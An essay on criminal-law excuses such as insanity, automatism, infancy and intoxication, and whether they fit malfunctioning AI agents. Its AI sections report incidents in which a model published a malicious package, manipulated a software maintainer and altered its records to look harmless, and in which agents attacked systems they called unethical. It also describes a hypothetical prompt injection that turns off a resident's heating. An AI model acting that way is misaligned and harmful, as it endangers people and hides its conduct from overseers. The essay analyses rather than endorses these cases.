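Marcia Baron, a philosopher whose objections Grainger discusses, replies that most children below the age of criminal responsibility are moral agents. People do blame a nine-year-old who bullies her brother, though less than they would blame an adult. Baron concludes that youth and mental illness usually excuse a person, and exempt them only in extreme cases. Simester concedes that a nine-year-old is a moral agent to some extent but denies that this is enough for a criminal conviction. Grainger adds that how much capacity someone needs may depend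 on how severe the consequences of blame are. This seems a good answer, because it explains how parents can consistently send the girl to her room while a court refuses to convict her.

Infancy exempts a child from criminal blame for everything she does, whereas insanity exempts a person only for a particular act. The Law Commission gives the example of a woman who has a learning disability but knows what stealing is and that she should not do it. Her diagnosis gives her no defence to a charge of theft.

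### Automatism

A sleepwalker's defence is that he did not act at all, in the sense that matters to a criminal court. This is more basic than a claim that he deserves no blame for what he did. Grainger likens him to a patient whose leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee. Because the plea denies a voluntary act, it is available for every crime, including those that require no guilty state of mind. The Law Commission's example is a driver who swerves into a pedestrian because a swarm of bees has flown into the car.

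The leading case is the House of Lords' *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty strangled a family friend and told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. His lawyers suggested that psychomotor epilepsy had made him unconscious of his actions. They asked the jury to acquit him on the ground of automatism or, failing that, to find him insane. The judge allowed the jury to consider only insanity, and the jury convicted him of murder.

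Bratty's lawyers had good reason to prefer automatism, because the defendant does not have to prove it. He must point to some evidence from which a jury could infer it, usually medical evidence, and the judge decides whether there is enough. If there is, the prosecution must satisfy the jury beyond reasonable doubt that he acted consciously and voluntarily. If defendants did not have to point to evidence first, one judge had remarked in an earlier case, prosecutors would have to prove at every trial that the defendant had not been sleepwalking. The House of Lords upheld Bratty's conviction. Epilepsy was the only cause anyone had suggested, and it counted as a disease of the mind, so the evidence could support only a defence of insanity, which Bratty had to prove.

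A plea of automatism also requires a total loss of control. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver had killed two people on the hard shoulder of a motorway. An expert testified that the monotony of the road had put him into a state of "driving without awareness", in which he could still make small corrections to his steering. He was acquitted, but the Court of Appeal said the defence should not have been left to the jury, because impaired or partial control is not automatism. On the same reasoning, judges in an earlier case had rejected the plea of a diabetic driver with dangerously low blood sugar, who had braked for a queue of traffic during a drive of about five miles.

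Sleepwalkers have fared better. *An International Comparison and Review of Self-Induced Intoxication Causing Automatism* (Glancy, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the Canadian case of Kenneth Parks, who drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' house at night, killed his mother-in-law and almost killed his father-in-law. Five medical experts agreed that he had been asleep, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal in 1992. His drive must have taken at least as much steering as the lorry driver's. Courts seem to excuse a sleeping driver for loss of consciousness, but to require a total loss of control from a driver who was awake. That stricter requirement is also hard to reconcile with fair opportunity, since someone with a little control left may have had no real chance of avoiding the crash. Fear of false pleas is probably a better explanation for it.

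A defendant who lost all control may still not go free, because English courts treat automatism differently depending on its cause. In *R v Quick* (1973), a nurse with diabetes attacked a patient after taking insulin and eating little. The Court of Appeal held that the insulin, an external cause, had lowered his blood sugar. He could therefore plead ordinary automatism, which leads to a simple acquittal. If the cause is internal, courts treat the condition as a disease of the mind, and the defendant must prove insanity. A defendant who does so receives the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity and may be sent to hospital.

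Barry Burgess hit a sleeping friend over the head with a bottle and then a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and the judge sent him to hospital. Burgess appealed, hoping for an ordinary acquittal, but in 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. It held that violence in sleep is abnormal and that his had an internal cause. Parks, who had much the same condition, was acquitted in Canada after killing someone.

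The line between internal and external causes is meant to protect the public. An internal condition may recur, and the special verdict lets a judge do something about it. But the Law Commission shows that the type of cause is a poor guide to danger. A diabetic who loses control after taking insulin as prescribed goes free, while one who loses control after missing a dose through no fault of his own is legally insane. If each man kept some control, a court might accept the second man's plea but would reject the first man's. One senior judge told the Commission that the distinction was "little short of a disgrace".

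In 2013, the Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing insanity with a verdict of "not criminally responsible by reason of recognised medical condition", which would cover both physical and mental conditions. The defendant would need to have completely lost, through no fault of his own, the capacity to judge the matter rationally, to understand that the act was wrong or to control his body. The Commission then put the work aside. Insanity is now listed in its *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025), but the project page, *The defence of insanity*, says only that work will start when resources allow.

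### A spiked drink

In *Ross v HM Advocate* (1991), Scotland's highest criminal court allowed the appeal of a man who had been drinking from a can of beer into which someone had secretly put LSD and several sedative tablets. Half an hour later he began screaming and attacking people with a knife, severely injuring several of them. The trial judge had told the jury that it could not acquit him. The five appeal judges held that a defendant has a defence if an external factor, which he neither brought on himself nor could have foreseen, caused a "total alienation of reason". *Automatism and Mental Disorder in Scots Criminal Law* explains that a person in this state did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong.

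The English case of *R v Kingston* (1994) had the opposite outcome. A man named Penn planned to blackmail Kingston, who was sexually attracted to boys. Penn drugged a boy and photographed Kingston sexually assaulting him. Kingston said that Penn had secretly drugged him too, and that without the drug he would have resisted the temptation. The trial judge told the jury that a drugged intent was still an intent, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because Kingston was not to blame for the circumstances in which he formed the intent. The House of Lords disagreed and restored the conviction.

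Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, summarises Lord Mustill's reasons against a new defence. The mental element of a crime depends on what the defendant intended, and he can intend an act without being morally at fault. A new defence would also invite false claims, and juries would have to assess expert evidence about a defendant's personality and how a range of drugs might weaken his restraint. The judge could take all this into account when sentencing.

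The two decisions are consistent, because Ross did not know what he was doing and Kingston did. *Intoxication*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, takes the same approach. Spiking matters only if it prevented the defendant from forming the intent or other state of mind that the offence requires. The prosecution must still prove that state of mind, and if it fails, the court acquits.

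Kingston's case is still uncomfortable because, if the drug took away his ability to resist, he had no fair opportunity to obey the law and had done nothing to put himself in that position. The Lords' practical worry, much like Morse's, was that nobody can reliably distinguish an irresistible desire from one the defendant did not resist.

### Diminished responsibility

English juries sometimes have to judge how far a person could control himself, for example when a defendant pleads diminished responsibility, a partial defence that applies only to murder. The defendant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a recognised medical condition caused an abnormality in his mental functioning. He must also prove that the abnormality substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgment or exercise self-control, and that it helps to explain the killing.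 If he does, the jury convicts him of manslaughter instead of murder.

In *R v Byrne* (1960), the defendant had strangled a young woman, and doctors testified that he had violent sexual desires that he found very difficult or impossible to control. He knew what he was doing and that it was wrong, so he had no insanity defence under the M'Naghten Rules. The Court of Criminal Appeal nevertheless replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter, though it left his life sentence in place. It held that diminished responsibility covers an impaired ability to control one's acts as well as an impaired understanding of them.

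That result helps explain why judges tolerate the inquiry that Lord Mustill rejected when the charge is murder. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, while a judge can choose the sentence for manslaughter. If a jury wrongly believes a killer's claim that he lacked control, he is still convicted of manslaughter. For other offences, the judge can already take the impairment into account when sentencing, so there is less need for a partial defence.

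### Going back to the earlier choice

A court can still convict a defendant who lost capacity if he was to blame for losing it. Emil Decina knew he had epilepsy and drove alone through Buffalo, New York. He had a seizure, and his car mounted the pavement and killed four children. In *People v Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that these facts could amount to the crime of killing through reckless or negligent driving, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had heard confidential medical evidence.

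The court focused on Decina's conscious decision to drive although he knew that he might have a seizure, and did not claim that he controlled the car during it. A dissenting judge objected that, on this reasoning, such a driver commits reckless driving whenever he drives, even if he arrives safely. That does follow, but it is not absurd, because many people drive dangerously and get home without hurting anyone.

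In the English case *Hill v Baxter* (1958), a driver who had crashed said he remembered almost nothing of the journey. The magistrates accepted that he had been unconscious and acquitted him. The High Court disagreed, because there was no proper evidence of a blackout and he might have fallen asleep. Sleep would not have excused him, since a driver usually feels drowsy first and ought to stop. Lord Goddard contrasted this with an attack by a swarm of bees, which a driver has no chance to prevent.

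Both cases depended on what the driver knew, or should have known, while he could still act on it. A Scottish court applied the same reasoning in 2000 to a man who drove while sleepwalking after a night's drinking. Glancy and colleagues report that he had experienced similar episodes before and knew that alcohol brought them on. Yet in *R v Gilbert* (2006), an English judge ordered the acquittal of a woman with diabetes who had caused a death while driving with low blood sugar. She had experienced three earlier episodes without warning and had not followed advice to check her blood sugar before setting out. Glancy and colleagues suggest the cases differ because she had not taken anything that made an attack more likely. But Decina had not done so either; his fault was driving at all. The acquittal looks generous, because if her attacks came without warning, she had more reason to take care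 before setting out.

In these driving cases, the earlier choice is part of the offence itself, because the law regulates driving and the driver was already driving badly. Voluntary intoxication raises a different problem. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the defendant attacked a pub landlord and several police officers after taking a large quantity of drugs over two days. He said that he remembered none of it, and his lawyers argued that he had lacked the state of mind that assault requires. The House of Lords upheld his convictions. The judges reasoned that a person who voluntarily gets into that condition is reckless, and that this recklessness can take the place of the missing state of mind.

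English courts apply this rule only to crimes of "basic intent", which include assault, manslaughter and most sexual offences. For crimes of "specific intent", such as murder and wounding with intent, the prosecution must prove that the defendant formed the intent, intoxicated or not. A defendant who was too intoxicated to form it is usually convicted of a lesser offence. In one case, a man who had taken LSD killed his girlfriend while believing that he was fighting snakes, and the jury convicted him of manslaughter rather than murder. Under *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland*, a man too drunk to know what he is doing likewise has a defence to murder but not to manslaughter. The CPS admits that courts have drawn the line between basic and specific intent in different ways.

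The courts have also had to decide which earlier choices are bad enough for a defendant to lose the excuse. Someone who drinks to find the courage to kill has no defence, even to murder. Someone who takes a drug with a reputation for making people aggressive or unpredictable is treated much like a drunk. But in *R v Hardie* (1985), a distressed man took some old Valium tablets to calm himself and then started a fire. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury should have considered whether taking the sedative was reckless. A defendant who knew he was drinking alcohol cannot use the drink's unexpected strength as an excuse.

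Courts limit how far back they look for fault. A man named Harris drank heavily and had psychotic episodes when he stopped. Days after one binge, he heard voices and set fire to his own house, endangering his neighbours. In 2013, the Court of Appeal accepted that his drinking had caused the illness but held that he was not intoxicated when he lit the fire. The jury should therefore have decided whether he was aware of the risk to his neighbours at the time. Without such a limit, a court could blame many ill people for choices they made years earlier. Some of those choices may not have been free, so the Law Commission would let a person with alcohol dependence syndrome plead a medical condition where an ordinary drunk could not.

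### A small fault and a great harm

Thomas Chan, a 19-year-old Canadian, ate "magic mushrooms" with friends in his mother's basement. He had taken similar drugs before and found the effects mild and pleasant. This time he began calling his mother and sister "Satan", ran to his father's house and stabbed him to death. Taking the mushrooms may have been foolish, but it was nothing like choosing to attack his father. If a court treats the choice to take the drug as a substitute for the choice to attack, it punishes him for a far more serious wrong than the one he chose.

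Canadian judges took this objection seriously. In *R v Daviault* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a man who had sexually assaulted a woman after drinking an enormous amount of brandy. It held that an intention to get drunk could not replace the mental element of sexual assault, and that extreme intoxication could therefore be a defence in rare cases. After a public outcry, Parliament largely reversed the decision by statute. Ontario's Court of Appeal struck the statute down in 2020, in a case involving a defendant named Chan, and observed that getting intoxicated is not in itself a marked departure from how reasonable people behave. The Supreme Court agreed in 2022 that the statute was unconstitutional.

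Supporters of the stricter rule have a fair point about victims. As Glancy and colleagues note, women and children suffer much of the violence in which drink and drugs play a part, and a full acquittal can look like a reward for getting drunk enough. Supporters can also cite an old principle that a man who destroys his own self-control should be no better off than a sober one. But this principle shows only that he deserves some blame, not that he deserves as much as someone who meant to do harm.

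A better defence of the rule is that criminal law often makes liability depend on luck. If two drivers run the same red light and one kills a pedestrian, that driver faces a much heavier penalty. Few people would think he should be excused because the other driver was equally at fault. However, running a red light is wrong because it may kill someone, so the death came from the very risk that made the choice wrong. The same is true of the harm in Decina's seizure and the Scottish sleepwalker's drive. It is much less clearly true of Chan, because most people who take mushrooms do not become violent.

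Parliament adopted something close to this distinction when it replaced the Canadian statute in June 2022. A person who was too intoxicated to control himself is now guilty of a violent offence only if his earlier consumption fell far below a reasonable person's standard of care. To decide this, the court must consider whether someone could have foreseen that the drug might cause extreme intoxication and lead the person taking it to hurt somebody. A defendant in Chan's position could point to his earlier uneventful experiences with the drug.

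## Is a malfunctioning AI agent like a person with impaired capacity?

The defendants in all those cases were human. Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel, was the first to work out in detail how criminal law might apply to a machine. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he argued that a court could convict an AI system itself if the system met every element of an offence. If a system can be guilty, it should presumably be able to plead a defence too.

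Hallevy's *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) covers such defences, including infancy, insanity, intoxication and loss of self-control, in the chapter *Negative Fault Elements and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which cites *Bratty*, *Quick* and the M'Naghten case. In his view, the mental element of an offence is what should be in the offender's mind, such as intention, while a defence concerns what should not be there.

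The defences matter only if a machine can meet the elements of an offence. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini explains why Hallevy thinks it can. Hallevy counts any physical performance as an act. He defines awareness as taking in facts through the senses and combining them into a general picture, which a robot prison guard does when it hears a noise, asks who is there and checks the answer against its memory. For intention, he borrows the presumption courts apply to people that someone who foresaw a result as very probable and went ahead anyway intended it.

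In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of an earlier book by Hallevy, Charney complains that Hallevy never states the minimum abilities a machine needs, and that the machines of the time fell short of Hallevy's own standard. Hallevy is less enthusiastic than his critics sometimes suggest. He allows in his preface that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, but calls such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

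Others have raised the comparison more briefly. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, repeats Hallevy's questions about whether a malfunctioning program could claim something like insanity, and whether a program with a virus could claim something like coercion or intoxication, but leaves both open. Ashton and Franklin, in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider whether a simple kind of learning agent might be an automaton. None of these writers had records like those of the 2026 incidents to test the comparison against.

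### Insanity

While publishing a malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. It resembles Grainger's gunman, who mistakes a crowd for a flock of geese. At first sight, it meets the half of the M'Naghten test about not knowing what one is doing.

The model's mistake came partly from a false statement in its instructions that it had no internet access. A sane person who relies on false information makes a mistake of fact, which can be explained without a disease. The model's handling of contrary evidence looks more like a defect of reason, because it explained away signs that it was dealing with a real system, while copies of the same model mostly recognised them.

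The replays are the main evidence against insanity. In them, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each gave Mythos 5 more reason to think its target was real. With one exception, it continued about as often as before.

These results do not show what the model took itself to be doing during the original incident. The gunman has a defence even if he would willingly have fired at people, because the M'Naghten test concerns what he knew, not what he would have done otherwise. But people normally attribute a belief to someone partly because it guides that person's actions. If researchers can change the supposed belief and the conduct stays the same, there is little reason to say that the model acted under a delusion. However, Anthropic's outright statement that the machine was on the public internet did make the model abandon its route, so the model's belief may have mattered when there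 was no room for doubt.

The other half of the M'Naghten test, not knowing that the act is wrong, fits no better. Agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that their actions were unethical. Mythos 5, when asked directly, often said that an attack would harm real people. If a human defendant made statements like these, they would count heavily against an insanity plea, as the remark about hanging did in *Windle*.

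Morse objected to tests of self-control because nobody can tell whether a person could not hold back or just did not. Investigators of an AI agent can get better evidence, since they can rerun the same decision under different conditions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, held back in every replay that included a direct prohibition from the operator. An agent that reliably obeys a prohibition was able to hold back, at least in those circumstances. It is less clear whether Mythos 5, which often continued despite strong warning signs, could have held back.

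The word "malfunction" is also hard to apply to a model. Doctors can call a delusion a disease because they know roughly how healthy people reason, but nobody has a comparable standard for models. If reinforcement learning strengthened a habit of explaining away obstacles, a model that does so is working as its training shaped it, even if the result is unwelcome. A damaged file would be more like a disease, because engineers could compare it with the original.

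### Automatism

Planned, goal-directed conduct is very unlike a reflex, so it is poor evidence of automatism. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that in the UK incident, Mythos 5 researched the software project's maintainers before trying to manipulate one of them and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Complicated behaviour does not rule out the plea. The Canadian courts acquitted Parks despite his long drive, because he was asleep. But if consciousness is what matters, the plea may cover far too much. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, cite a definition on which a movement is voluntary only if conscious mental representations guide it. They point out that if AI cannot have mental states, it is unclear how any of its behaviour could be voluntary. The heating agent would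 then be an automaton even on the nights when it kept everyone warm, so the plea would not help explain what went wrong on the night it cut off the flat. If control is what matters instead, the agent had a good deal of it.

Ashton and Franklin discuss simpler agents, trained by "model-free" reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error without building a picture of how the world works. Once trained, such an agent looks up an action for each situation without reflection. Ashton and Franklin liken this to the fast, intuitive thinking that some psychologists call System 1. They argue that intention does not require planning, since people do many things intentionally out of habit, though they say that perhaps such an agent could not act intentionally if that kind of thinking amounted to automatism. They think that provocation, a defence for someone who has momentarily and reasonably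 lost control, fits System 1 thinking better than automatism does, and it only reduces blame. The case for automatism is weaker still for agents that write out their reasoning and change their plans when something fails.

Giannini reports that Hallevy dismisses as outdated the requirement that an act be a willed movement, and adds that this is far from the dominant view. Dropping this requirement makes it easy to say that a machine acted, but it also removes the usual reason for acquitting a sleepwalker, whose movements are not willed.

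Automatism fits some failures. Suppose the heating agent had decided to leave the flat's heating unchanged, but a faulty controller had turned its command into an order to switch the heating off. The agent's decision would not have caused the outcome. But investigators could find such a fault by ordinary means, so the agent's opacity would hardly matter.

### A planted instruction

Suppose instead that an outsider sends the apartment block an email with a hidden instruction for any AI agent that reads it to turn off the heating in that flat, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, and it is the closest match to any of the excuses because, as with a spiked drink, the cause came from outside and the agent did nothing to bring it about. Investigators could also replay the night without the email to see whether the agent would have left the heating on, which they can't do with a person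 whose drink was spiked.

Yet an agent that follows a planted instruction is more like the defendant in *R v Kingston* (no connection with the author of the same name) than like Ross. Both men's drinks were spiked, but Ross had a defence because he did not know what he was doing, while the defendant in *Kingston* did know and had none. The agent usually still reasons competently as it reads the instruction, works out how to carry it out and does so. If English judges treated it as they treated that defendant, it would have no defence.

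Coercion, Kingston's other suggestion, fits poorly because the hidden line contains no threat. A better comparison may be a caretaker who receives a letter, forged in the manager's name, telling him to shut down a boiler. The caretaker's mind is sound, but someone has lied to him. If he honestly believed the letter, he has an answer to a charge of deliberately causing harm. Whether he should have telephoned to check is a separate question. A drug is a better comparison when an outsider tampers with the model itself, for instance by corrupting its training data, because that changes how the agent responds in general.

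### Infancy

A child can do something skilfully without grasping what is at stake, and so can an AI agent. The heating agent managed tariffs and thermostats well enough to save money but may not have recognised why a cold flat was dangerous for an elderly resident. The infancy defence also has an advantage over the others, because it depends on age and a court does not have to find out why a nine-year-old lit the match.

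Nothing about an agent corresponds to a child's age, however. Age is a tolerable guide to judgement because most children develop at broadly similar rates and in a similar order. An agent's abilities are much more uneven. It may write software better than most adults and still miss something a small child would notice, such as an old person shivering. A court could not tell from the agent's version number or training date whether it was good at a particular task.

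Children also grow up, and adults can be lenient with a girl who has burned down a barn partly because they expect her to remember it and learn. An agent running on a fixed model may learn nothing from the resident's hypothermia, and may make the same misjudgement the next night in another building. The developer may replace the model with a better one, but that is more like hiring a different caretaker than teaching the first one.

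Infancy rules also protect the child. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create them through one's own actions. Children have full legal personhood but only partial legal agency. Sparing a child a criminal trial respects her interests as a person with rights. An AI agent is not currently a legal person, so it does not need this protection.

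### Is there anything to excuse?

Matt needed the excuse of duress because a court could otherwise have blamed him for hitting Victor. But no court could have convicted the heating agent, even if it had been working perfectly and had cut off the flat's heating deliberately. Whether it malfunctioned therefore makes no difference to its own liability, and this is the most serious objection to describing it as an impaired person.

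Exemption is the better category for a malfunctioning AI agent. Abbott and Sarch call this the broad form of the "eligibility challenge", which holds that AI falls outside criminal law altogether because it cannot deliberate and weigh reasons. They treat the infancy and insanity defences as evidence that punishment presupposes the capacity for culpable conduct. An essay in the European Review of Books similarly argues that pigs, which medieval courts used to try, are poor targets for blame, as are children and mentally ill people.

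Hallevy would reject the premise, since he thinks AI systems can meet the requirements of an offence. In his early work, he saw no substantive legal difference between convicting a machine and convicting a corporation, which has no mind of its own either. But *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that corporate criminal liability still presupposes a guilty human whose intention a court can attribute to the company. Abbott and Sarch add that a corporation consists of people, whereas an AI system may not involve anyone whose state of mind a court could attribute to it. If there is such a person, prosecutors can usually charge them directly.

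That answers the analogy, but it does not prove that AI must always be exempt. Abbott and Sarch think lawmakers could build a coherent concept of AI guilt. They define legal culpability as conduct that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. A company shows that kind of disregard through its procedures if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on. An AI system that could take people's interests into account, but acted as though they hardly mattered, might do the same. Courts would then need excuses for AI, which they don't need now because under present law there is nothing to excuse.

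### Inside or outside the agent

English courts distinguish between internal and external causes of lost control. This distinction was already hard to defend for people, and it is harder to draw for an AI agent.

It can be hard to say whether an AI agent's malfunction had an internal or an external cause, because one company may have made both the agent's mind and the limits on it. Mythos 5's readiness to assume it is in a simulation might count as internal, because it lies in the model's weights. But Anthropic trained those weights and decided which practice tasks to leave out, and it could equally call that omission an outside influence on the model, as the insulin was in Quick's case. The deployer's standing instructions raise the same difficulty, because they come from outside the model but are part of the service that the manager bought. A court could classify them either way, and its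 choice would not show who was careless.

The distinction between internal and external causes is meant to pick out conditions that may recur, but it also fails to do this for AI agents. An external cause can recur just as easily, since a planted instruction that works on one copy of a model may work on thousands, while an internal fault may disappear when the developer releases an update. Courts can test whether the harm will happen again more directly by replaying the incident than by deciding where the cause lay.

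### Opacity and incapacity

A defendant cannot establish insanity by showing that nobody can explain his crime. Courts convict burglars without knowing why they chose one house over another and without examining their brains. Abbott and Sarch suggest that courts could approach AI similarly. To decide whether an autonomous vehicle intended to hit a pedestrian, for example, they could ask whether it monitored its surroundings for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusted its course accordingly. Experts might need to explain only in general terms how such a system works.

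This objection is largely right. Opacity is a limit on what investigators know, so it doesn't show that an agent lacks capacity. The agent may have plenty of ability that nobody understands. In the Opus 4.7 replays, for example, researchers found out what would stop the model but could not fully explain why it had started.

The argument is limited because courts rely on shared experience to infer human intentions. Jurors know from their own lives what someone who climbs through a window at night is likely to want. They have no experience of being a language model, and Mythos 5's inconsistent answers about its surroundings show how easily an observer could misread one. The presumption that adults are sane also rests on long experience with adults. Courts have less reason to presume that an unfamiliar agent understands what it is doing, but an unexplained act does not show that it lacks that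 understanding.

### Punishing the agent

Some lawyers want to punish AI systems despite these objections. The strongest case for doing so is what Abbott and Sarch call a Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person acted with criminal fault. They imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and send it to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

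A milder case occurred in 2015, when Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy items for an art exhibition and had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy. This was not a Hard AI Crime, because prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the money and hosted the exhibition.

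Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI systems could do some good. Current systems would not respond to the threat of punishment, but their developers and owners might take more care if a court could order a valuable system destroyed. A conviction might also vindicate the victims. Legislators could overcome the legal obstacles by creating strict liability offences for AI and by placing a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms. A system could then be guilty of failing to perform that duty, without having committed a voluntary act. On their view, punishing AI would not be unjust to it, because it has no interests of its own.

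Abbott and Sarch still decide against punishing AI systems. Destroying a system would also hurt innocent people who own it or rely on it. Convicting it might suggest that AI is an actor on a par with human beings, and could encourage people to trust it in ways they should not. A court would also have to recognise the system as a legal person, and legal persons tend to acquire rights. Abbott and Sarch call this "rights creep" and point to the rights that American corporations have gained. They are also wary of justifying punishment by the satisfaction it gives victims, since a demand for revenge may be unjust however many people share it. The European Review of Books recounts that in 1916 more than 2,500 people gathered in Tennessee to watch the hanging of an elephant that had killed her trainer.

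The deterrent argument seems weak in any case, because all the deterrence works through people. Fining the owner would have much the same effect without putting software on trial. People can also make a dangerous agent safe without a conviction, as OpenAI did when it deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Abbott and Sarch prefer to give each AI system a "Responsible Person", usually the manufacturer or supplier of a commercial product, who would commit an offence by negligently failing to supervise the system. They have serious reservations about punishing that person when they are not at fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also rejects criminal responsibility for agents, partly because authorities would struggle in practice to give an agent a traceable identity.

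### What the comparison is useful for

Even if the agent has nothing to be excused from, asking which excuse it resembles can help investigators decide which people to look at and what to look for. If the agent persistently misreads its situation, the developer's tests matter because they may show that staff had seen the problem before. If a command was corrupted, investigators would look at whoever maintained the equipment.

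This works only if investigators can tell one kind of failure from another. They may not be able to in the heating case, because the log fits several explanations. The comparison to infancy is more useful because it requires no diagnosis. If the agent is exempt for everything it does, as a small child is, people can ask who gave it control of the heating, and with what safeguards, even if nobody learns why it acted.

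The agent's status also affects whether the humans can be convicted as accomplices. Someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime can be guilty as an accomplice. But *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that the other person must have committed a crime, and that what an AI system does is not a crime, whatever harm results. A manager who knew that the agent was likely to freeze a resident could therefore escape conviction as its accomplice, and prosecutors would need another basis for convicting him.

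## Who answers for harm done by someone who cannot be blamed?

Prosecutors have another basis for convicting a manager who knowingly uses an AI agent to freeze a resident. Under the rule of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a person who cannot be blamed is guilty of it as if he had done it himself. Other rules deal with people who were in charge of an impaired person, supplied the drug that impaired him, or kept a dangerous animal. If these rules were applied to harm done by an AI agent, the responsible party would depend on which rule was used.

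### The instigator

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts the sixteenth-century English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife committed no crime, because she did not know about the poison. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had meant to kill his wife.

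An innocent agent can also be a sane adult. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975), Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife, who did not consent. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction for rape because he may have believed that she consented. It upheld Leak's conviction because he knew that she did not and had brought the act about. Someone who tricked an AI agent into attacking a real company by telling it that the company was a practice target would be in Leak's position, and the agent would be in Cogan's.

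Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code sets out the general rule, and the Marshall Islands enacted a version of it. Under that version, given in UNODC's *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity*, a person answers for someone else's conduct if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" and has the culpability that the offence requires. According to PolicyRisk's *Guilt Established by Causing or Aiding Innocent Party*, a commentary on a similar rule in Guam, California's penal code lists the people an offender might use in this way, including children under 14, the insane, drunks and people acting under duress.

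An AI agent is not a person, so these words do not strictly cover it. Hallevy proposed treating it as an innocent agent anyway, under a "perpetration-via-another" model. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that the perpetrator would then be either the programmer or the user. Prosecutors may not need the model. Someone who rigs a shotgun to fire when a door opens has shot whoever opens it, whether or not the gun counts as an innocent agent. Either way, a court could convict a manager who told the agent to freeze the resident out, or an outsider who planted that instruction in an email. The agent's opacity would hardly matter, because the guilty mind is the human's.

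In *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) quote a warning that robots can "splinter a criminal act", so that a person has the guilty mind but a machine performs the act. The doctrine of innocent agency addresses this by treating the machine's act as the person's. It can also apply when an AI agent hires people online. Suppose a man planning a bombing sets an AI agent to work, and it pays one stranger to buy fertiliser and another to rent storage space. If neither stranger knows of the plan, responsibility passes to him.

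Under the same requirement of culpability, a user who set a lawful task escapes criminal liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme. The user's instruction led to the scheme, but the user never intended to defraud anybody. The manager in the heating case asked for a smaller bill, so he too lacked the intention required for an offence of deliberately causing harm.

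The manager could still be charged with an offence that requires only recklessness or serious carelessness, and if the resident had died, prosecutors might have considered manslaughter by gross negligence. Hallevy's second model, which covers offences that were a natural and probable consequence of what someone set out to do, is meant for cases like this. But the prosecution would then have to prove the manager's own carelessness, and the rule about innocent agents would add little.

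The position is less clear when a user tries to commit one crime through an agent and the agent commits another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the user would answer for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw that it might happen. The paper relies on a 1985 decision about accomplices that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention, so the gap in liability is somewhat wider in England than the paper suggests.

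The paper considers whether a user, a developer, an agent and a hired human would be liable in each of five situations. Of the 20 results, it finds clear liability in only one, that of the user who meant to commit the crime. The count makes the problem look worse than it is, because five of the results concern the agent itself, which no court could convict. Still, innocent agency does not cover most of the people behind an agent that went wrong by itself.

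### The supervisor

In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a boy of about four wandered out of a nursery school onto a busy road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. Nobody could blame the boy, and the House of Lords did not blame his teacher, since she had been bandaging another child. It held the council liable to the driver's widow because the council could not adequately explain how so small a child could get out through the gate.

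In English law, a claimant who wants parents or a school to pay for damage done by a child normally has to prove careless supervision. The widow succeeded because a four-year-old alone on a main road is itself a sign of carelessness.

German law presumes that the supervisor was at fault. Section 832 of the civil code (LawEuro, *German Civil Code (BGB)*) covers anyone with a legal duty to supervise a child, or an adult whose mental or physical condition requires it. The supervisor must pay for damage that person unlawfully causes unless he can show that he supervised properly or that the damage would have happened anyway. Swiss law has a similar rule, translated by droit-bilingue.ch, which makes the head of a household liable unless he supervised it as diligently as people would normally expect. Where necessary, he must also alert the authorities to a mentally ill member's condition so that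 they can take precautions.

Two decisions of Japan's Supreme Court under a comparable rule show the limits of these presumptions. In the first, from 2015, an 11-year-old boy had kicked a football out of a school playground, and an elderly motorcyclist swerved to avoid it, fell and later died. The court rejected the claim against the boy's parents because practising free kicks is not normally dangerous and they had brought him up with ordinary care. In 2016, the court rejected a railway company's claim against the family of a man with dementia who had wandered onto the line and been killed. It held that neither his wife, who was in her eighties, nor his son had a supervisor's legal duty.

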